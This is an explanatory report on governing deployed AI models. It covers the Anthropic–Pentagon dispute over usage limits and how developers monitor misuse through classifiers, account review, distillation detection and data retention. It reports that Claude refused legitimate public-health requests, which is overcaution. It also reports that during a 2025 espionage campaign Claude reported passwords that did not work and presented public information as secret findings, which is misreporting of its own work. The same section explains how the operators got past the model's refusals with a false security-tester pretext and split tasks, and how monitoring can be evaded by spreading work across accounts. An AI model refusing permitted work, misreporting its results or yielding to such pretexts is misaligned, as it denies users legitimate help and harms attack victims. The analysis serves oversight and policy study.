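Firms that adapt models can improve safety as well as weaken it. Scale AI used further training to make Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models safer in four areas of risk. This suits customers like the analyst at the defence agency, because no outside firm can monitor the agency's isolated network. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties don't automatically carry over to a modified model, and proposes a checklist on which the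 firm that modified it would record whether it repeated the safety tests afterwards. The firm may have little legal reason to repeat them, since under EU guidelines it takes on a developer's duties only if its modification is significant.

The original developer can also forbid harmful uses in its licence. Somebody then has to find violators, and usually only the owner of the rights can sue them. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

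| Firm | What it can see after release | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Public reports and complaints | Publish a safer version, enforce its licence |
| Hosting site | Uploads, descriptions and complaints | Remove or hide a model, suspend the uploader |
| Adapter | Its own version and test results | Add or restore safety training |
| Cloud provider | The customer, chips and hours | Close the account |
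| Application developer | Its users' requests and the replies | Filter replies, block users |

None of these firms can stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer and publishes nothing. Many smaller models now run on ordinary consumer hardware.

### The case for openness

The same privacy also has legitimate uses. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. DeepSeek argues that security teams can use local models for defence. Thinking Machines adds that open weights let people inspect and revise the assumptions a developer has trained into a model. It also argues that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

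*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the stronger claim that restricting access may reduce safety. Most countries can't train a frontier model or even rent the chips locally. A 2024 study it cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such data centres, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Without open-weight models, governments and firms elsewhere would have to depend on a few foreign providers or turn to unofficial channels and suppliers with less oversight.

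The evidence for this last step is thin. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But these were public tools, many of which run on a developer's servers, where the developer can still see the requests. The survey suggests that people ignore bans, but not that they move to less supervised models. The paper also points out that customers can undo safety training in closed models when the developer sells fine-tuning. The developer keeps the modified copy, though, and can test or withdraw it.

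The paper objects specifically to restriction without a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. It favours releasing weights and having the chips check how people use them, but Ansari's taxonomy rates the necessary hardware as still needing research.

Thinking Machines suggests releasing powerful models in stages, which doesn't require new chips. The developer would first give access to security teams and monitored customers, then widen it as the evidence allowed. The stages would have to be short. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models at six to twelve months, so defenders may have less than a year before another developer publishes an equally capable model. The developer can withdraw access at any stage before it publishes the weights.

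## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon: usage limits on someone else's network

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control of how people use it. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military for use on classified networks that the company can't access. In 2026 it refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its supply chain. Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon keeps its models on cloud servers where OpenAI can run its own checks.

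### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the military began to use Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

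The fullest account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

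In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models could remove only the first objection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him.

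On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential to national security, although the first treated it as a danger.

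Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws, one from 2010 that covers national-security systems and a broader one from 2018. Anthropic sued in California and also in the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to that court.

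### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic's commercial service relies on trained refusals, automated checks such as classifiers, and contract terms. The military's version kept only parts of these.

Trained refusals are in the weights, so they work even on a network Anthropic can't reach. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. This training may make Claude less likely to help with surveillance, but Claude has only the information in its input, which may not show whether a photograph comes from an exercise or a battlefield, or whether an officer will review the answer before anyone fires.

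Refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would do the forbidden work to satisfy the Pentagon. The California court described the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Both can be true, since a model may refuse some surveillance requests but not reliably refuse all of them. A customer that signed a new contract but kept the old model might still get refusals.

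Classifiers did almost nothing to help Anthropic enforce its usage limits. Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If someone used the model for mass surveillance, the warning would be in the customer's own records.

That left the contract, and a contract term is only useful if someone can discover a breach. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts. In April 2026 it told the appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified networks, as Newsday reported. It also said it has no "kill switch". In California, the Pentagon produced no evidence to the contrary. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it.

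Anthropic could still ask how its technology was used. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about its technology's part in the operation, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use, but the Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask, which would leave nobody outside the military checking whether the military kept to the terms.

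### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Yet the contract permits "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected.

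OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. The military uses the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI says these arrangements let it verify independently that the military respects the red lines, and it criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism is partly fair, given how little Anthropic could see.

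| Way of holding a limit | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model, wherever it runs | In the model; OpenAI won't supply one without safety training | The model doesn't know how people will use its answer |
| Classifiers | Record scores that Anthropic can't see; can't block | OpenAI runs and updates them | They see requests, not the operation around them |
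| Contract terms | Two outright prohibitions | All lawful uses, with conditions | Somebody has to discover the breach |

The published contract language is weaker than the red lines. It rules out using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". If no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't prohibit the AI from directing it. The next sentence requires rigorous testing before the military uses AI in autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if the contract banned all such uses.

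OpenAI says that the contract fixes today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen the limits. In the published excerpts, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that identifies a particular version. The excerpts cite the surveillance laws by their ordinary names, and the years in those names are when Congress passed them. The excerpts therefore don't show whether the contract fixes the current versions of those laws, though the full contract might.

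On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Including bought data closes a gap, because an agency might be able to buy records of people's movements that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. But Amodei had also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on intentional surveillance doesn't cover that.

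Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business, so his assessment is not neutral. The label fits the original contract wording better than the cloud arrangement. If OpenAI's classifiers work as the company describes, OpenAI can access requests in a way Anthropic never could.

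### Do autonomous weapons need a model on board?

OpenAI's main argument about weapons is that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself or on a device near it. This is true of some weapons. A signal to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and back down to a data centre takes about 0.24 seconds. The reply takes just as long, and the model needs time to produce it. An incoming missile travelling at a kilometre a second would cover nearly 500 metres during the transmission delay alone. An enemy can also jam the link, so a weapon that has to work without communications needs its software on board.

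But many weapons can operate with a short delay. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes a system in which Claude identifies an object as a military target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. A drone circling above a road for hours could send its video to a data centre and receive the order to fire a few seconds later. Human pilots already fly armed drones over satellite links. If a cloud model replaced the pilot, the weapon would become fully autonomous without any change to the aircraft.

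The military could also ask a cloud model to help write targeting software and then install that software on a drone. OpenAI might see the programming requests, but nothing would pass through its servers when the drone attacked.

Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI would have to recognise the rest from the requests it receives. But a human analyst and an automatic weapon could send the same request, such as a photograph to be checked for a tank. The safety property is that a person decides before the weapon fires, and that decision would come after the reply had left OpenAI's servers. The cleared engineers may be more useful here than any classifier, because someone who helps connect the model to a military system can find out what else is connected to it, provided the military shows them the whole system.

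### Recognising surveillance one request at a time

Mass surveillance is even harder to recognise from individual requests. An investigator might ask a model to summarise a man's posts, match his phone number to an address and list the people he meets. This is ordinary police work if the man is a suspect and a judge has approved the search, but it is mass surveillance if the same requests are made for 300,000 people. A classifier that reads one request at a time could give the same answer in both cases. The text of a request also may not show whether the man is American, whether there is a warrant or where the data came from.

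False alarms add to the problem. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day and a thousand of them belong to a forbidden surveillance programme. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct. If each alert took two minutes to check, OpenAI would need about 45 people with security clearances working eight-hour shifts every day. They would also need more information than the classifier had, because the text alone would be ambiguous.

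OpenAI would do better to look for patterns across requests. Searches on 300,000 people in a month would average 10,000 a day, which should stand out if they came from one account. To notice the pattern, OpenAI would have to keep the requests and link those that concern different people. It would then hold a sensitive list of everyone the military was investigating, which would be useful to a foreign spy. The military could also divide the searches among many accounts, or have the model write a program that searches the data without using the model.

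One surveillance limit in the agreement is much easier to check. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI can enforce this largely by controlling who gets an account, although another office could still pass results to those agencies.

### The Pentagon's case against built-in limits

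The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability in combat. An officer who plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that it will work throughout. If it refuses a request halfway through, there may be no time to switch to another model, and people could die. The appeals court's majority took this concern seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

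Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over some lawful military uses, because he thinks this leaves commanders uncertain.

This reasoning applies best to trained refusals. Neither the developer nor the customer can list in advance every request a model will refuse, and tests cover only a sample of possible situations. The reasoning is much weaker for contract terms, because a contract clause can't make a model stop during a battle, and Anthropic couldn't stop the model either.

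The evidence that refusals had already caused trouble is limited. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once. But in California, the government repeatedly cited the incident at the public-health agency, which used the commercial model. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over the limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

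The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in the four-page memo behind the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated versions, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its true concern. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

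If the Pentagon mainly feared interference by a supplier, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI runs the safety checks on its model and can update them while the military is using it. The clearest difference between the two deals is that OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in California. Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

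The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's behaviour supported this finding. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." News reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin saw no sign that Hegseth had properly considered milder measures, such as ordinary procurement rules. She set aside the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors. The government had already admitted that no law authorised the boycott. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

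The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

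On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Rao. The 2018 law refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of dangerous acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training restrictions into it, and that these restrictions can deny the military a function it wants. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

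In response to Anthropic's point about the kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This is reasonable, since a model can fall well behind its rivals within a year. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and the old one keeps working in the meantime. Dependence on a supplier's next product is a real weakness, though its effects would be much slower than those of a sudden shutdown in battle.

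Lin had faulted Hegseth for not explaining why milder measures would fail. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break because the alternative was to examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. It also found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

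Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words listed with it, which include sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. She would therefore require an act that is intentionally subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

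In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Henderson's warning seems justified. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has promised not to supply the Pentagon with a model that lacks safety training. On the majority's reading, that training could count as manipulation too. The secretary would still have to determine that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but the majority gave Hegseth wide discretion on that question. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, even though trained refusal is the only one of the three safeguards that works on a network the developer can't see.

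On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the military and its contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work, but civilian agencies can use it.

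## Misuse monitoring by the model developer: cyber-espionage and distillation

Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, but most of its customers reach Claude over the internet, which lets the company check each request, refuse it and close the account that sent it. No other firm in the supply chain has quite this combination of powers. Anthropic used them in 2025 against state-backed hackers and in 2026 against rival developers it accused of copying Claude's abilities.

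### What the developer sees

A software firm building on Claude opens an account, gives a payment method and receives a key that its program attaches to every request. The model developer's servers receive each prompt and produce the reply, so the developer has the text of both. It also knows each request's arrival time, its network address and the account that paid for it. By comparing accounts, it might discover that forty of them use the same credit card.

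The model developer can't see what a customer does with a reply, and it may not know who typed the question, for example when a phone company uses the model to run a chatbot for its own customers.

Developers screen prompts with an input classifier and replies with an output classifier. The output classifier can cut a reply off partway, which helps when a user has disguised a request well enough to get past the input classifier. When either classifier flags an exchange, the developer can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model or keep it for review.

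Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes many flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to the launch text quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, this happens when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), and the user is notified. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

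The early classifiers were crude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to bring in the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer classifiers step in about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity, and 85% less often on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Professional researchers still run into them, so Anthropic is opening Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to people and organisations it has vetted, which provides some of the information that the text of a request lacks.

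Flags also accumulate on accounts. Reviewers can look at an account's history and decide whether to warn the customer, restrict the account or ban it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the limits on this review for the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system logs each access in a record they can't change.

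### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

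People chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

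While hacking, Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than anyone can type.

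Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems that might detect such attacks earlier.

The bans cut off those accounts but could not remove the hackers from networks the group had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. Only the victims could lock those teams out, so notifying them may have mattered more than the bans.

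Almost everything public about the case comes from Anthropic. Its report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the hackers worked unnoticed. It also names no victims who could confirm the attribution. Anthropic sells Claude for cyber defence, a use the report recommends. But a company has little reason to invent an attack by its own product.

### Why each request can look harmless

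Companies regularly hire specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. These testers scan for open services, try passwords and look through databases, and they may ask Claude for help with each step. A spy can send Claude exactly the same requests. The difference is whether the network's owner agreed to the attack, and a user can lie about that in the prompt.

Misuse is harder to detect when the attacker splits the work into separate tasks, because the plan that connects them is on the attacker's computer. As with mass surveillance, the developer has to read an account's requests together to see the pattern. Scanning one bank's network is ordinary for a security tester, but probing a bank, a chemical company and a foreign ministry from the same account in one week is much harder to explain.

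Reading requests together also helps with false alarms. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, 100 of them malicious, and has a classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false flags

About one flag in 1,050 is correct. The developer might accept that error rate if flagged requests are only sent to a weaker model. It could not reasonably ban anyone because of a flag, since it would ban about a thousand innocent customers for every guilty one.

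Now suppose the harmless conversations come from a million accounts with about 100 each, and the developer reviews an account only after three flags. If false flags occur at random, a legitimate account has about a 0.015% chance of being reviewed. The attackers' chance of being reviewed depends on how many accounts they use.

| Flags needed for a review | Honest accounts reviewed | Attackers' accounts reviewed, if 2 accounts hold 50 malicious conversations each | Attackers' accounts reviewed, if 100 accounts hold one each |
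|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 95,000 | 2 | About 95 |
| 2 | About 4,600 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | About 150 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Probably none | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of three flags, a few employees could review every case in about a week and would almost certainly find both attackers. But in practice, false flags cluster at security firms and biology laboratories rather than occurring at random, so many of the reviewed accounts would belong to honest professionals of the kind the hackers pretended to be. The last column shows a more serious problem, because an attacker can easily open another account.

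### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is usually legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In the 2026 dispute, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distil competitors' models.

A developer is badly placed to enforce a ban on distillation, because the training on its model's replies happens on another company's computers. The developer can see only the questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that any consultancy might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

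In that February announcement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its later accusations involved much larger numbers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two senators, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures from a September report.

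| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
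| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

The increase may partly reflect better detection, and the two Alibaba figures overlap. Almost 25,000 accounts produced the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, an average of about 26 a day each. A programmer with an AI assistant could easily exceed that.

The evidence therefore came mostly from connections between accounts. Anthropic found that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Details attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Other companies had observed some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, but its claims are specific and together make a good case that the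 three companies were behind the accounts.

OpenAI made similar complaints (Fudan University, 2026). In April a White House memo accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

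The advisory lists which models each company allegedly copied, but gives little evidence that a reader could check. At least one detail must be wrong, because the advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025. This is a careless mistake in a document that accuses companies by name, though it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

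China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

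The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and the advisory calls it legitimate. The American complaint is about how the companies got access, allegedly through fake accounts, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't answer it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China.

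It is much less certain how much the copying helped. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Counting exchanges can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much a model learned from them.

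Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, since the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That seems right, because a company collecting answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals. But the company can add its own safety training, so the danger depends largely on what it does before release. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product.

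The agencies recommend that developers subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. This could make the copied data less useful, though the Chinese companies already test for this, according to the advisory. It would also harm honest customers whom a classifier flagged by mistake, and they might never find out. Anthropic tried a similar approach when it launched Fable 5, silently weakening answers to people working on frontier language models. After strong criticism, it switched to telling them that a weaker model was answering, according to Understanding AI.

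Anthropic has since made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. New accounts can no longer collect training data by the well-known method of editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that its measures left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. The company also said the measures could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but 0.1% of 100 million requests would still be 100,000.

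### Customers whose data nobody keeps

A developer can review an account's history only if it has kept the prompts and replies. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, under which the developer deletes both as soon as it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot later compare it with other requests.

Anthropic ended this option for its strongest models in June 2026, at least by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, now up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and sets a minimum retention of 30 days. Anthropic keeps flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Thirty days would have been long enough for the ten-day espionage investigation, but a patient attacker could spread the work over several months.

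Many regulated companies could not accept the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company is introducing in stages. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for suspicious patterns. The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention.

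Warning the customer is sensible when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is much less useful when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic's classifiers and power to ban still apply in that case. A group of hackers would also probably struggle to qualify for the arrangement, so they might find it easier to steal a key from a company that has qualified.

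OpenAI is testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI could then act against a dishonest customer, but it would have trouble telling one correct warning from a thousand false ones without seeing the text.

Other developers can exempt large customers too. By default, Google doesn't log prompts to most of its own models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a negotiated master agreement with its cloud business. This policy is in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also sets stricter rules for some newer models.

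A developer can also overlook traffic on its own platforms. Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on 133 million chats with contractors, who help train its models by rating replies. An earlier risk report had not covered these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low".

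### Models sold through another firm's cloud

Many companies buy access to Claude or GPT from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which already handle their billing and security. The model is the same, but the developer may no longer be able to see how people use it. Who holds the logs depends on the cloud and sometimes on the model.

| Model and cloud | Who holds the logs | What the model developer can see |
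|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, for up to 30 days | No prompts or replies; Amazon's staff review flagged ones |
| Older Claude models on Bedrock, such as Opus 4.8 | Nobody | Nothing |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Amazon, flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days | No prompts or replies |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google, for up to 30 days | Its automated tools can search the logs |
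| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as the data processor | Flagged prompts and replies can go to its safety team |
| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's own systems and staff do the monitoring |

The Amazon rules, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*, changed within months. In June, customers had to let Amazon send their Fable 5 prompts to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Amazon now says it shares no content with model developers and does the human review Anthropic requires. Eligible customers are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026.

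On Google Cloud, customers must allow Google to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, though Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model on Foundry and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged material can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic's safety team. Microsoft itself monitors the use of models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, and lets some large customers apply to change that monitoring.

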